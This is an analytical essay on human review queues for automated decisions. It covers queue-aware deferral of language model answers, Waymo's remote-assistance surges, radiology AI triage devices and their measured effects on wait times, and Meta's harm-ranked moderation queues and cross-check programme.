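Chow's rule assigns a fixed penalty to each review, but in a busy queue each new case also delays the cases behind it. The workload limits in the bank fraud experiments didn't account for this delay either. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) includes it in the decision to send a case for review.

Their model runs in rounds. In each round a question may arrive, a language model answers it, and the system sees how confident the answer is. The system can release the answer, at a cost c if it is wrong, or send the question to a queue for human experts. Sending it costs r for the review, plus a small charge for every round that each question spends in the queue. If b questions are already waiting and p is the chance that the answer is wrong, the best policy is to defer when

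p × c > M(b), that is, when p > M(b)/c.

M(b) is r plus the expected increase in all later costs from adding one more question to the queue. The formula is Chow's rule with a review cost that rises as the queue gets longer, so deferring becomes harder to justify.

The experiments set c at 1, r at 0.25 and the waiting charge at 0.03 a round. The experts finish a question in 35% of rounds, and the queue holds at most eight. In the last round, when no more questions are coming, the paper's formulas make a question worth deferring if its chance of error is above 31% with an empty queue, 65% with four questions waiting and 91% with seven. The threshold would be 25% if reviews were immediate. Earlier in the session, the actual threshold is never below 31%, because deferring a question would make later ones wait as well.

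The system starts with no data on how often the model is right at each level of confidence. It gets that data only from questions it defers, and only after an expert has reviewed them. KL-PBD, an algorithm by Saketos and colleagues, assumes the lowest accuracy consistent with the answers seen so far. It therefore defers more at levels with little data, though it defers less when the queue is long. If it used the plain average instead, a lucky run of right answers from the model could make it stop deferring at that level, and no further reviews would come in to correct the estimate. The random sample of Texas essays guards against the same problem.

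The tests used two small language models on two sets of mathematics problems and one of medical exam questions. The confidence level was the share of 20 attempts that gave the same answer. The measure of performance was regret, the extra loss compared with the best policy for someone who already knew the model's accuracy at each confidence level. On the medical questions, agreement was a weak sign of accuracy. When all 20 attempts agreed, the larger model was right 79% of the time and the smaller one 68%. A policy that treated the share of matching answers as the probability of being right had 20 to 65 times the regret of the best version of the algorithm. On the mathematics problems, agreement was informative, and the same policy was competitive with KL-PBD. Rules that ignored the queue generally did far worse than the algorithm when experts were slow, and about as well when every question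 got an immediate answer.

The study used no real experts and assumes that experts always give the right answer, but remote workers make mistakes. According to Senator Markey's office, a federal investigation found that a Waymo car passed a school bus that had its stop sign out after relying on wrong information from a remote worker. The model also assumes that rounds are independent and that the mix of easy and hard questions stays the same. The second assumption failed in San Francisco.

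In the invented surge, one extra request at the start makes the queue longer by one until it clears an hour later, adding a total of one hour of waiting spread over thousands of other requests. If each minute a car is stopped costs a dollar, that request costs 60 dollars on top of the review. In the earlier example with a 10-dollar review, a 5,000-dollar error and a perfect reviewer, the threshold for requesting review would rise from 0.2% to 1.4%. An extra request ten minutes before the queue clears adds only 10 dollars. Extra requests add the most waiting at the start, when the queue is still short, so a threshold based only on queue length rises too late. To raise it in time, the operator has to recognise the blackout itself.

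### Four ways to respond, and their costs

An operator facing a surge can add staff, raise the threshold at which cars ask for help, give the cars somewhere safe to wait, or take cars off the road. The table applies each option to the hypothetical surge of 9,000 requests an hour.

| Response | Effect on the surge | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| More staff | 75 workers can just keep pace | Half of them have nothing to do at the usual 4,500 requests an hour |
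| Higher threshold under load | 6,000 requests an hour reach the staff, and no lasting queue forms | A human check on 1,000 decisions in 20 minutes |
| Safe default while waiting | The queue still reaches 1,000, but the cars are out of the traffic | Passengers' time, and space at the curb |
| Smaller fleet | With a third fewer cars, requests fall to about 6,000 an hour | A third of the rides |

Adding staff is the only one of the four options that keeps the queue from building up without giving up checks or rides. Seventy-five workers would still have no slack, and running at 90% of capacity would take about 84. An operator can't hire them during a blackout. Waymo's remote workers need a driver's licence, a clean driving history, a background check and a drug test. They are based in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines, and if they share one queue, all of them can help a city in trouble,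 but cars elsewhere will wait longer. Supervisor Mahmood wanted Waymo to be able to draw on a much larger workforce in emergencies. According to SFCTA, Waymo's representatives declined to say when capacity would increase.

Raising the threshold is close to what Waymo has done. Waymo can now mark a region as having a blackout, which gives the cars more information and reduces the number of requests about dark signals. The company loses little by requesting help less often if the information makes the software's decisions more accurate, but if it only makes the cars more likely to proceed, the same decisions get fewer checks. Waymo's descriptions fit both readings, since it says the updates give "more context" and let the cars proceed "more decisively". The figure of 7,000 crossings doesn't settle the question, because it doesn't separate the crossings that a person confirmed from the rest.

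William Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, argued that the cars could have avoided the jams if they had been allowed to proceed without the extra check. He may be right about dark signals, where the rule for a four-way stop is simple, but flooded roads are a reason not to apply the idea generally. Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 vehicles in May 2026 after some drove into flooded streets in Texas, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026).

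A safe default limits the harm a long wait can cause. Several companies told Senator Markey's office that their cars are often designed to reach a "minimal risk condition", typically by pulling off the road, if they can't get a timely answer from a remote worker. On December 20, some of Waymo's cars stayed stopped at intersections instead. Smith says a system that simply pauses in an active lane, which a human driver would not do, arguably belongs in a lower class of automation than one that can manage without help. Pulling over isn't always possible, because the curb may be full or the car may already be in the middle of a jammed intersection. But it still works if the phone network fails along with the power, a possibility Smith raises, when cars couldn't reach remote workers no matter how many were available.

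Once cars are stuck, the order in which staff respond to them also matters, because freeing one car may free the cars behind it. Waymo told the hearing that it had created a kind of triage for operational problems. Hospitals that reorder scans by urgency must also choose who waits.

Taking cars off the road is the surest remedy, and Koopman said Waymo should have done it as soon as its vehicles started having trouble. But a suspension removes rides when people may need them most. On December 20, the outage had also disrupted some subway stations. A suspension takes time to work, too, because the cars still have to finish their trips and return to their depots through the same dark intersections, sending requests for help on the way.

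Waymo faced the same decision in November 2026, when the shared cause was rain. The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026), an entry in a registry of AI incidents, reports that the company had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet in advance. Cars still got stuck on flooded streets, including one that blocked an intersection, and Waymo paused the service at about 11 a.m. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) described several cars blocking intersections because they seemed unable or unwilling to drive through water. Before the next storm, on November 23, Waymo stopped the service at 4 a.m. and did not say when it would resume, so its Bay Area riders had to find other transport during the week of Thanksgiving.

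## Hospital scan lists reordered by suspected urgency

Many hospitals now use computer-aided triage software, which checks each new scan for an urgent condition, such as a stroke, a bleed in the brain or a clot in the lungs, and moves suspicious scans up the radiologist's list. Without the software, radiologists read scans in order of arrival, except when a doctor asks for an immediate reading.

A radiologist still reads every scan, so the deferral rate is 100% and a mistake by the software affects only how long patients wait. But waiting can do serious harm. *Evaluation of wait-time-saving effectiveness of triage algorithms* (Thompson, Levine and colleagues, 2023) cites a meta-analysis in which each 15 minutes of earlier treatment left 3.9% of stroke patients with less disability.

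### What the device may do and claim

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorized the first of these devices, for strokes caused by a blocked large artery, in February 2018. The FDA (2020) then added the new class to its rules as 21 CFR 892.2080. By late 2025 it had cleared more than 87 such devices, according to *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices* (Mastrianni, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025).

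The devices are in class II, the middle of three risk classes. Makers generally get a new one cleared by showing that it is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. They must also summarize their performance tests. According to FindLaw's copy of the rule, *Radiological computer aided triage and notification software*, the summary must include the algorithm's accuracy, its effectiveness at triage (for example, how much sooner clinicians review the prioritized images), and the statistical uncertainty of both. Makers must also break down the results by factors that could affect them, such as the stage of disease and the scanner.

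The FDA describes devices in this class as providing no information from their image analysis other than triage and notification. A maker therefore can't claim that its device diagnoses a bleed, or that an unflagged scan is clear. The radiologist sees only a flag or no flag, so a scan that barely crossed the threshold gets the same flag as an obvious bleed.

### Why the gain depends on a queue

A scan list reordered by suspected urgency is a priority queue. Moving a flagged scan up the list gets it read sooner only when other scans are waiting, so the gain depends on how busy the radiologist is.

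FDA researchers built a model of this, called QuCAD. In the simplest version of the model, one radiologist reads scans that arrive at random, every kind of scan takes the same time on average, and the radiologist interrupts an unflagged scan whenever a flagged one arrives. Let T be the average reading time, u the share of the radiologist's time in use, and f the share of scans that the device flags. Without the device, the average wait is the one-worker formula from the robotaxi example, T × u/(1 − u). With the device, the standard results are

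wait for a flagged scan = T × fu / (1 − fu)

wait for an unflagged scan = T / ((1 − fu)(1 − u)) − T.

Unflagged scans never delay a flagged one, so a flagged scan waits as long as it would if the radiologist had only flagged scans to read. The first formula is therefore the ordinary one with fu in place of u.

Suppose 1,000 scans arrive and 100 show the condition. The device has a sensitivity of 90%, so it flags 90 of the 100. Its specificity is also 90%, so it wrongly flags 90 of the other 900. That makes 180 flagged scans, half of them false alarms. The ten missed cases are among the 820 unflagged scans, which are read after all the flagged ones. The table gives average waits in minutes if each reading takes ten minutes.

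| Radiologist's time in use | Any scan, no device | Flagged scans | Unflagged scans | All 100 patients with the condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 4.3 | 0.6 | 5.1 | 1.0 |
| 50% | 10 | 1.0 | 12.0 | 2.1 |
| 80% | 40 | 1.7 | 48.4 | 6.4 |
| 90% | 90 | 1.9 | 109.3 | 12.7 |

At 30%, the device saves patients with the condition about three minutes on average, because they would wait only four minutes without it. It saves them about 34 minutes at 80% and about 77 at 90%. The last column averages 90 patients who are read almost at once with ten who wait longer than they would without the device. Those ten wait about 8 minutes longer at 80% and about 19 minutes longer at 90%.

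In this model, the device doesn't reduce the total waiting time. At 80%, the 180 flagged scans each wait about 38 minutes less, a total of 6,900 minutes, and the other 820 together wait 6,900 minutes more. Half of the time saved goes to the 90 people whose scans the device flagged by mistake.

Thompson and colleagues assumed a slightly better device, with 95% sensitivity and about 89% specificity. Their summary chart shows a saving of roughly 36 minutes when the radiologist is 80% busy, which matches the formulas above. Their text also mentions "about an hour", which matches neither the chart nor the formulas. The saving was smaller with two radiologists, and it barely changed when half of all scans were emergencies that went ahead of everything else. They checked the mathematics against simulations that put each simulated patient through the queue twice, with and without the device.

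Many radiologists would rather finish the scan they are reading before turning to a flagged one. If they do, a flagged scan in the 80% example waits about nine minutes instead of two, and the average saving falls from 34 minutes to 27. Mastrianni and colleagues found the same ratio in their simulations, where interrupting saved 1.25 times as much time as finishing first.

The threshold for a flag works differently here than in the earlier cases, because a flag makes other patients wait longer without adding to the number of scans to be read. A device that flags nothing or everything saves no time, because the list stays in order of arrival. In the 2023 model, the best setting in between saved about 40 minutes.

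### Time saved in practice

In *Impact of AI-Triage on Radiologist Report Turnaround Time* (2025), Thompson, Fergus and colleagues, a team of FDA staff and University of Chicago radiologists, tested the model against records from an academic hospital. They examined 11,252 chest scans of patients with suspected lung clots, 4,694 from before the hospital introduced a triage device and 6,558 from after. For patients who had a clot, they measured the time from the end of the scan to the first report.

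During working hours, the average fell by 22 minutes (95% interval 6 to 39), from 68.9 to 46.7. On nights, weekends and holidays it fell from 44.8 to 42.0 minutes, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model had predicted savings of 30 minutes in working hours and 2 minutes at other times. New scans of all kinds arrived every 2.2 minutes on average in working hours and every 3.2 minutes at other times, so the device helped when the list was longer, as the theory predicts.

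The agreement is encouraging, but the test was fairly loose. The records didn't show how many radiologists were on duty, so the researchers ran the model with two to five, based on the department's estimate of three or four. They also had to drop 5,327 scans, about a third of the original set, because the hand-entered scan time was later than the report time. Smaller errors in the hand-entered times probably remain in the other scans. The period with the device ran from about December 2019 to April 2022, mostly during the Covid-19 pandemic, when the department's workload may have changed for reasons unrelated to the device.

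Studies elsewhere disagree. The same paper lists earlier work on lung clots, including a significant saving of 12 minutes in a study by Batra and colleagues and a nonsignificant one of 8 minutes in a study by Rothenberg and colleagues. For collapsed lungs on chest X-rays, Radiology Business' *Real-world use of AI algorithm for collapsed lung cuts radiologist reporting times* reports a large drop at a single institution. For brain bleeds, Enesco, in *Does AI Improve Diagnostic Accuracy of Intracranial Haemorrhage?*, reports no gain in a study by Savage and colleagues. That study covered 9,954 head scans, according to AuntMinnie's *Does AI actually improve radiologists' diagnostic performance for ICH?*

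| Patients | Average used | Without the device | With the device |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lung clot, working hours (Chicago) | Mean | 69 minutes | 47 minutes |
| Lung clot, other hours (Chicago) | Mean | 45 minutes | 42 minutes |
| Lung clot (Rothenberg) | Mean | 52 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Lung clot on a scan done for another reason (Topff) | Median | 5.4 days | 2.5 hours |
| Collapsed lung | Median | 186 minutes | 100 minutes |
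| Brain bleed (Savage) | Mean | 147 minutes | 150 minutes |

The largest gain was in a study by Topff and colleagues, which the Chicago paper also cites, and it fits the queue model. Nobody suspected a clot in those patients, so their scans waited in a routine list for days. However, another study of unsuspected clots found no significant change. The brain bleed result is harder to explain, because an average of 147 minutes leaves plenty of time to save. Doctors may already have been asking for quick readings for the patients who looked worst, or much of the time may have passed after the radiologist opened the scan.

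Part of the disagreement comes from how hospitals install the devices. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* summarizes a review by Momin and colleagues of 38 studies, in which software that reordered the list cut turnaround time by 43.7%, while software that only displayed a notice cut it by 7.6%. *Active Reprioritization of the Reading Worklist Using Artificial Intelligence* (O'Neill, Xi and colleagues, 2020) tested both methods for brain bleeds in one busy practice. Health Imaging reports that pop-up notices had no effect on waits there, while reordering cut them from 15.75 to 12.01 minutes. Reordering puts the flagged scan next, so the radiologist doesn't have to stop and act on a notice.

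### When a faster report changes nothing

The strongest test of reordering is a randomized trial in England. *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026) analysed 93,326 chest X-rays that family doctors had requested at five hospital groups between July 2023 and December 2024. Software examined every X-ray for abnormalities, and the people writing the reports could always see its findings. At each site, the researchers randomly chose the days on which the software also moved suspicious X-rays forward for immediate reporting, so the trial isolated the effect of the order.

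| Median time from X-ray | Usual order | Suspicious X-rays first |
|---|---|---|
| To the report | 47.0 hours | 34.1 hours |
| To a CT scan | 53 days | 53 days |
| To a CT scan, if within 14 days | 8 days | 8 days |
| To a lung cancer diagnosis | 46 days | 44 days |
| To the start of cancer treatment | 72.5 days | 76 days |

The two-day gap in the time to diagnosis could easily be due to chance. Only the report came significantly sooner. The cancers' stage at diagnosis didn't differ significantly either, and hospitals did about as many same-day CT scans on the prioritized days (88) as on the others (84). Saving 13 hours on a report makes little difference when the next scan is eight days away. In an earlier and much smaller study by members of the same team, the median time to diagnosis fell from 63 days to 32, but a radiographer reported the X-ray immediately and sent patients for a CT scan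 the same day. Woznitza and colleagues conclude that hospitals should not use AI to reorder these X-rays.

Even the 13 hours may be an overestimate. The backlog was about two days long, so a flagged X-ray from a prioritized day could overtake X-rays from the day before, which might have been in the comparison group. That would have lengthened that group's waits. The software also marked an opacity, a dense or hazy patch, on more than 19,000 X-rays, at least a fifth of the total, while 0.6% of X-rays led to a lung cancer diagnosis.

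Strokes are different because a treatment team can act on a result within minutes. *Artificial Intelligence Across the Radiology Workflow* cites a study of a device for blocked brain arteries in which the team was notified 22 minutes sooner and treatment began 23 minutes sooner. If the benefit in the meta-analysis is proportional to the time saved, starting treatment 23 minutes sooner would leave about 6% of treated patients with less disability.

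Petry and colleagues compared hospital stays before and after a hospital introduced a triage device. The average stay fell from 10.92 to 9.62 days for patients with brain bleeds, according to the *Systematic review of commercial artificial intelligence tools*, and from 7.91 to 5.83 days for patients with lung clots, according to *Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management of Pulmonary Embolism*. Both changes were statistically significant, but a report that arrives perhaps 20 minutes sooner seems unlikely to shorten a stay by two days on its own, so other changes at the hospital over the same period probably account for some of the difference.

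A device can also change which treatment patients get. *Impact of an Artificial Intelligence-Guided Pulmonary Embolism Response Team (AIPERT)* describes a hospital network where software alerted a specialist team to lung clots. Transfers to the team rose from 36 in the period before the software to 72 in its first year and 75 in its second. Over the same periods, procedures to remove clots through a catheter rose from 10 to 18 to 28. The counts don't show whether the additional patients needed the procedure.

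### Patients without a flag

The ten missed patients in the worked example wait longer because the device flags 18% of the list. In the Chicago study, the radiologists who read the clot scans also read hundreds of thousands of other images, and the device would have flagged well under 1% of the total. A missed clot there would have waited only seconds longer than it would have without the device. The harm from one device for one rare condition is small, but it grows as hospitals add devices.

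Mastrianni and colleagues modelled this with brain scans. In their scenario, one device looks for blocked arteries and another for subdural bleeds, which collect under the skull, but neither looks for subarachnoid bleeds, which occur around the brain and are also urgent. If a radiologist is busy 80% of the time and every scan takes 30 minutes, the formulas above give a wait of about two hours without the devices. With both devices, patients with the first two conditions wait less than 20 minutes on average, while those with subarachnoid bleeds wait about 24 minutes longer than they would without the devices.

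False alarms can accidentally help these patients. The device for subdural bleeds analyses the same kind of scan, so if its threshold is low enough, it also wrongly flags many subarachnoid bleeds and moves them up the list. The scenario is hypothetical, and the researchers had no hospital data to check it against. But a maker's test of a single device would not reveal the problem, because the test covers only patients with the condition the device targets.

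To limit long delays, doctors can still ask for an immediate reading when a patient looks very ill, whatever the device found. The hospital could also set a maximum wait, after which an unflagged scan moves to the front of the list. Neither would do much for a patient with mild symptoms and a dangerous clot whose scan waits an extra 20 minutes on a busy afternoon, a delay within any reasonable limit.

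In the English trial, the software found nothing abnormal on the X-rays of 55 of the 558 patients with lung cancer. The human report was also normal for 33 of them, and their median time to diagnosis was 177 days. The human report was abnormal for the other 22, and their median was 50 days, compared with 38 days when both the software and the human found something abnormal. The difference between 50 and 38 days could be due to chance. These figures combine days with and without reordering, so they show how many cancers the software would give low priority but not how much that delayed diagnosis.

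Radiologists might also read unflagged scans less carefully. In the worked example, one in two flagged scans shows the condition, compared with one in 82 unflagged scans, so someone who has just cleared the flagged scans has good reason to expect nothing in the rest. Woznitza and colleagues call this vigilance fatigue, and also worry that too many false alarms could make readers stop trusting the flags. Their trial measured neither effect. Vigilance fatigue is worth taking seriously, since radiologists in the German breast screening study found fewer cancers in scans tagged normal when they could see the tag, and clinicians missed more illnesses when a tool withheld its prediction.

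If readers do relax, a scan with a bleed the device missed would not only wait longer but also get a less careful reading. A hospital could check for this by having a second radiologist reread a random sample of unflagged scans, much as Texas does with its essays, and comparing the miss rate with the rate before it adopted the device.

### Why results vary between hospitals

A device with the same sensitivity and specificity in two hospitals can still perform differently if the condition is rarer in one of them. If only 10 of 1,000 scans show the condition, a device with 90% for both correctly flags 9 scans and wrongly flags 99, so about one flag in 12 is right. The time saved hardly changes, at about 35 minutes per affected patient when the radiologist is 80% busy, because the device still flags the same share of affected patients. But a radiologist who finds nothing in 11 of every 12 flagged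 scans is more likely to start ignoring the flags.

Accuracy varies too. FDA-cleared devices for brain bleeds average 93.6% sensitivity and 93.4% specificity in their makers' summaries, according to Mastrianni and colleagues. The device in the Chicago study had a sensitivity of 90.6% in its maker's test (95% interval 82.2% to 95.9%), so it could miss from 4 to 18 of every 100 clots. In *Diagnostic Accuracy and Time Efficiency of Artificial Intelligence for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection*, a device for brain bleeds was more sensitive in patients who came to the emergency department with neurological symptoms, had fewer false alarms in patients with injuries, and did somewhat worse on night shifts. One study in the *Systematic review of commercial artificial intelligence tools* found performance highest in emergency patients and lowest in outpatients. Yet outpatient settings had some of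 the largest time savings in the review by Momin and colleagues, presumably because their lists are long.

Average turnaround time is a poor way to notice such differences. If sensitivity in the worked example fell from 90% to 75%, the average saving for patients with the condition would fall only from 34 minutes to 27, but the number of these patients waiting behind the flagged scans would rise from 10 to 25. To see that rise, a hospital has to find the patients who turned out to have the condition but were not flagged, and record how long each of them waited.

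## Meta's review queues: ranking posts by likely harm

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has far more posts to check than its reviewers could read. The order of its queues therefore determines which posts a person sees at all, whereas triage software only changes the order of a list that radiologists will eventually finish. Meta told its Oversight Board, an outside panel it created to review its moderation, that it was making about 100 million attempts a day to enforce its rules. In its *Policy advisory opinion on Meta's cross-check program*, published in December 2022, the board calculated that Meta would make a million mistakes a day even if 99% of those decisions were right.

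### Removal, demotion and human review

Meta's software checks each new post against the company's rules. According to Meta's *How We Review Content* (2020), the software may remove a post automatically when a violation is nearly certain. When there is more doubt, it ranks the post for human reviewers by how severe the suspected violation is, how fast the post is spreading, and how likely it is to break a rule. Meta gave the same three factors in November 2024. Meta says it also demotes some potentially harmful posts, showing them to fewer people while they wait for a reviewer.

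Reviewers used to spend the vast majority of their time on posts that users had reported, and Meta says they spent too much of that time on minor violations or plainly harmless posts. Software now decides many of those reports. In 2020 Ryan Barnes, a Facebook product manager, said the company expected to automate more decisions about posts that had less severe violations and weren't spreading quickly, according to VentureBeat's *Facebook's redoubled AI efforts won't stop the spread of harmful content*.

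Meta's *How technology helps prioritize review* describes a step before the ranking that sends each post to reviewers with the right language and expertise. A post in Urdu therefore competes mainly with other Urdu posts, and its chance of review depends partly on how many Urdu readers Meta employs.

### Probability times severity times reach

Meta's public descriptions don't give weights for the three factors. The simplest way to combine them is to multiply:

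expected harm = p × s × v

Here p is the chance that the post breaks a rule, s is the harm each view causes if it does, and v is the number of views still to come.

Suppose post A is 60% likely to break a rule and will get 100 views, while post B is 15% likely to break one and will get a million. If the suspected violations are equally severe (s = 1), the expected harm is 0.60 × 100 = 60 for A and 0.15 × 1,000,000 = 150,000 for B. A's violation would have to be 2,500 times as severe as B's for the two posts to rank equally.

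A rule that sends the least certain cases to people would make the opposite choice. The software is almost undecided about A and 85% sure that B is allowed, so A would go to a reviewer and B would stay up without review. The table adds three more invented posts, and the reviewers have time to read two of the five.

| Post | Chance it breaks a rule | Expected views | Severity per view | Expected harm | Least certain two | Most harmful two |
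|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 100 | 1 | 60 | Review | – |
| B | 15% | 1,000,000 | 1 | 150,000 | – | Review |
| C | 45% | 2,000 | 1 | 900 | Review | – |
| D | 30% | 10,000 | 5 | 15,000 | – | Review |
| E (a threat three people will see) | 70% | 3 | 10 | 21 | – | – |

If posts stay up unless a reviewer removes them, harm ranking prevents 165,000 units of expected harm, while uncertainty routing prevents 960. However, reviewers will find nothing wrong with B about 85% of the time. A queue of popular, mostly harmless posts could make them less attentive, as a list of mostly normal scans might do to radiologists.

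Harm ranking works badly for near-certain violations. A post with a million expected views and a 99% chance of breaking a rule scores 990,000 and goes to the top of the queue, where a reviewer will almost always confirm what the software found. If the software removes such posts before ranking the queue, reviewers can spend their time on posts where their judgment could change the outcome.

The number of views also cancels out of the automatic decision, because wrongly leaving a post up and wrongly removing it both do more harm as the audience grows. The threshold then depends only on how bad one mistake is compared with the other, as it did for rejecting bank applicants.

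A company that requires 95% confidence for removal acts as if hiding an allowed post were 19 times as bad, per view, as showing a violating one. At 99%, the ratio is 99. The number of views determines whether a case is worth a reviewer's time, just as Chow's rule requires less doubt to send a case to review when errors do more harm. Removal can also bring a strike against the author's account, and enough strikes lead to suspension, so demotion can reasonably start at a lower confidence than removal.

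Since v counts only future views, a post's rank should fall as it waits. Meta told the Board that a post gets most of its views while it is new. If post B got half of its remaining views each day, it would have about 31,000 of its million left after five days, and the expected harm a reviewer could prevent would have dropped from 150,000 to about 4,700.

### Cross-check: a second queue for wrongful removals

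Harm ranking is meant to find posts left up by mistake, while cross-check, which Meta started in 2013, is meant to prevent mistaken penalties. When software or a reviewer decides that a post breaks a rule, cross-check can delay the penalty until more people have reviewed the post.

In its *Policy Advisory Opinion Request* (2021), Facebook told the Board that its teams originally listed the accounts that would receive this protection, using criteria such as the type of user (elected officials, journalists, important business partners, human rights organisations) and the number of followers. Until September 2020, most employees could add an account. Reviewers generally took cases in order of arrival until 2020, when Facebook began ranking most of them by the sensitivity of the account, the severity of the suspected violation, and the severity of the penalty. Until May 2021, Facebook also let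 some users avoid a strike by deleting an offending post themselves within 12 to 48 hours.

The Wall Street Journal revealed the scale of the programme in September 2021, using documents from a former employee, Frances Haugen. Tech Policy Press' *Examining Meta's Cross-Check Program* reports that the Journal found the system exempted high-profile users from some or all of Facebook's rules. The documents showed that the programme covered millions of accounts and had allowed billions of views of posts that Facebook would otherwise have taken down, according to Engadget's *Meta's Oversight Board finds cross-check puts 'business concerns' ahead of human rights*.

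Facebook gave the Board a smaller number, about 550,000 listed users and other accounts on October 1, 2021. Meta's *Reviewing high-impact content accurately via our cross-check system* gives about 660,000 for October 16. These figures may differ from the Journal's partly because the company had already begun to change the lists.

The best-known case involved the Brazilian footballer Neymar, who posted intimate imagery of another person without consent. The Oversight Board cites press reports that the video stayed up for more than a day and was viewed 56 million times. Meta blamed a backlog. It also told the Board that it had only removed the post, although it would normally have disabled the account.

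The harm formula would have put this post at or near the top of any queue because Neymar's account had more than 100 million followers and the violation was clear and severe. The post stayed up because listed accounts' posts stayed up by default and the people who could remove it were busy.

### How the two routes worked

By 2022 cross-check had two routes. Early Response Secondary Review, which Meta has since renamed, covered listed accounts. The newer route, General Secondary Review, was open to any post. An algorithm called the cross-check ranker selected posts for it based on the sensitivity of the topic and the account, the severity of the penalty, the chance that the penalty was a mistake, and the predicted reach. These criteria are close to the harm formula, but with the probability of a wrongful removal in place of the probability of a violation.

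The figures below come from the Oversight Board and cover 2021 and the first half of 2022.

| | Listed accounts | Posts chosen by the ranker |
|---|---|---|
| Extra human review | Guaranteed | Only if reviewers have time |
| While the post waits | Stays up until a decision | Stays up two to four days, then gets the original penalty |
| Average time to a decision | More than 5 days; about 12 in the US, about 17 in Afghanistan and Syria | Not given |
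| Longest wait | 222 days | Four days |
| Share of reviewed posts found to break no rule | 30% to 90%, depending on the period | About 80%, later about 70% |

Meta's target for the first review of a listed account's post was 12 to 120 hours, so the average decision took longer than the slowest target. Meta said the posts that waited longest were ones it had judged less severe. Reviewing more severe posts first is right, but by the example above, a post could reach nearly all of its audience even if Meta reviewed it in five days.

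The sequence of reviews also favoured leaving posts up. A listed account's post could go through as many as five reviews, and it stayed up for good as soon as any reviewer cleared it. Suppose each reviewer is right 90% of the time and their mistakes are independent. With two extra reviews, the number Meta guaranteed before any removal, 19% of violating posts survive and 1% of non-violating posts are removed. With four extra reviews, 34% of violating posts survive. Meta told the Board that it preferred to err towards leaving posts up because of "the perception of censorship."

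The shortage of reviewers had the opposite effect on posts chosen by the ranker. The regional teams reviewed posts from listed accounts first, so many ranked posts ran out of time and received the original penalty without another look. Suppose 1,000 ranked posts enter the queue, reviewers reach 600, and 70% of the posts break no rule. If that rate also holds for the 400 they don't reach, 280 posts are wrongly removed. The real proportion might be lower, because the posts that time out are probably those the ranker rated less likely to be mistakes. Still, Meta had reason to think more reviewers would prevent many wrongful removals, and it didn't supply them.

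Cross-check was tiny compared with the number of errors it was meant to address. Facebook reported several thousand cross-check reviews a day. Even if 5,000 reviews each corrected a mistake, they would fix only 0.5% of the Board's hypothetical million mistakes a day.

The Board also found that Meta gave more protection where it earned more revenue. The United States and Canada had 9% of Facebook's monthly users but 20% of the accounts on the lists, and 42% of the posts reviewed through the list route. Average revenue per person in those countries was around three times that in Europe and about 12 times that in Asia-Pacific. Meta had a team to enrol government officials, and businesses could qualify by meeting a minimum level of spending or revenue, but it had no comparable system for finding journalists and human rights defenders.

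Meta couldn't show the Oversight Board that cross-check made decisions more accurate. It measured success by how often reviewers overturned the first decision, but that rate, as with the rescored essays in Texas, doesn't show which decision was right. In a 2022 case, Meta couldn't explain to the Board why two human reviewers had wrongly removed a news outlet's post, partly because it didn't require moderators to record their reasons.

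### What the Board advised and Meta accepted

The Board made 32 recommendations. Meta replied in March 2023, in an update to its *Requesting Oversight Board Guidance on Our Cross-Check System* (2021), that it would carry out 11 in full and 15 in part, study one, and take no action on five. The main ones, with the reasons Meta gave, were:

| The Board's advice | Meta's answer |
|---|---|
| Separate accounts listed for human rights reasons from those listed for business reasons | In part, since the line is not always easy to draw |
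| Don't delay all action on suspected severe violations during review | Yes, and it already removed some of the most severe |
| Run no backlog, and don't achieve this by selecting fewer posts | Yes |
| Stop automatically putting listed accounts ahead of ranked posts | In part |
| Use past overturn rates to decide what happens to a post while it waits | In part, as a guide to improving the system but not for new decisions |
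| Publish the number of views that violating posts collect during review | No |
| Publicly mark the accounts of protected politicians, media and business partners | No, because attackers might target them |
| Let users apply for protection | No, because people would try to game it |

Meta said it did not use overturn rates because they could create an assumption of guilt before the review. That concern is partly reasonable if the rates are for whole countries or languages, since an honest user would suffer for other people's posts. But leaving every post up is also an assumption, and the cross-check ranker already estimates the probability of a mistake, which probably needs data on past decisions. The Board's proposal would have applied the same kind of estimate to the waiting period, when most of the harm happens.

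Meta's refusal to publish how many views violating posts receive during cross-check review is more important. Those views measure the harm cross-check causes, in the same units as the harm formula. Without them, outsiders can't compare that harm with the number of wrongful removals the programme prevents.

Meta kept the business lists after the Board's advice. In its November 2024 description, it still included "advertisers of high value" to protect revenue. By then it had added a form that let users ask to be left off the lists.

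Meta also described a separate system, Dynamic Multi Review, which sends a post to several reviewers and takes the majority view. It asks for more reviews when a post is spreading quickly, has many views or could do serious harm. With three independent reviewers who are each right 90% of the time, the majority is wrong on 2.8% of posts, whether or not the posts break a rule. The system therefore avoids the lopsided errors of cross-check, and it needs no list of names. In March 2025, Meta asked the Board how to extend cross-check to more users. Meta says the result included more investment in Dynamic Multi Review.

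### Changes since January 2025

In January 2025, Meta announced that its automated detection would concentrate on illegal and high-severity violations, such as terrorism, child sexual exploitation, drugs, fraud and scams. For less severe violations, it would usually wait for someone to report a post. It would also require much higher confidence before removing a post, and end most demotions. The company estimated that one or two in every ten of its recent removals might have been mistakes, a much higher error rate than in the Board's example, which assumed 99% accuracy.

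Raising the confidence needed for removal gives more weight to wrongly hidden posts. Going from 90% to 95%, for example, would raise the implied weight from 9 to 19. Waiting for reports is a bigger change, because a post with high expected harm may never enter the queue. Reports work well when the target sees the post, but they work badly when everyone who sees it approves, as in a closed group that organises harassment.

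Meta said it had also begun using large language models for a second opinion on some posts before taking action. In its integrity report for the first quarter of 2025, it added that the models were removing posts from the review queues when they were highly confident that the posts broke no rules. This frees reviewers for doubtful posts, but people will miss the models' confident errors unless they also check a random sample, as in Texas.

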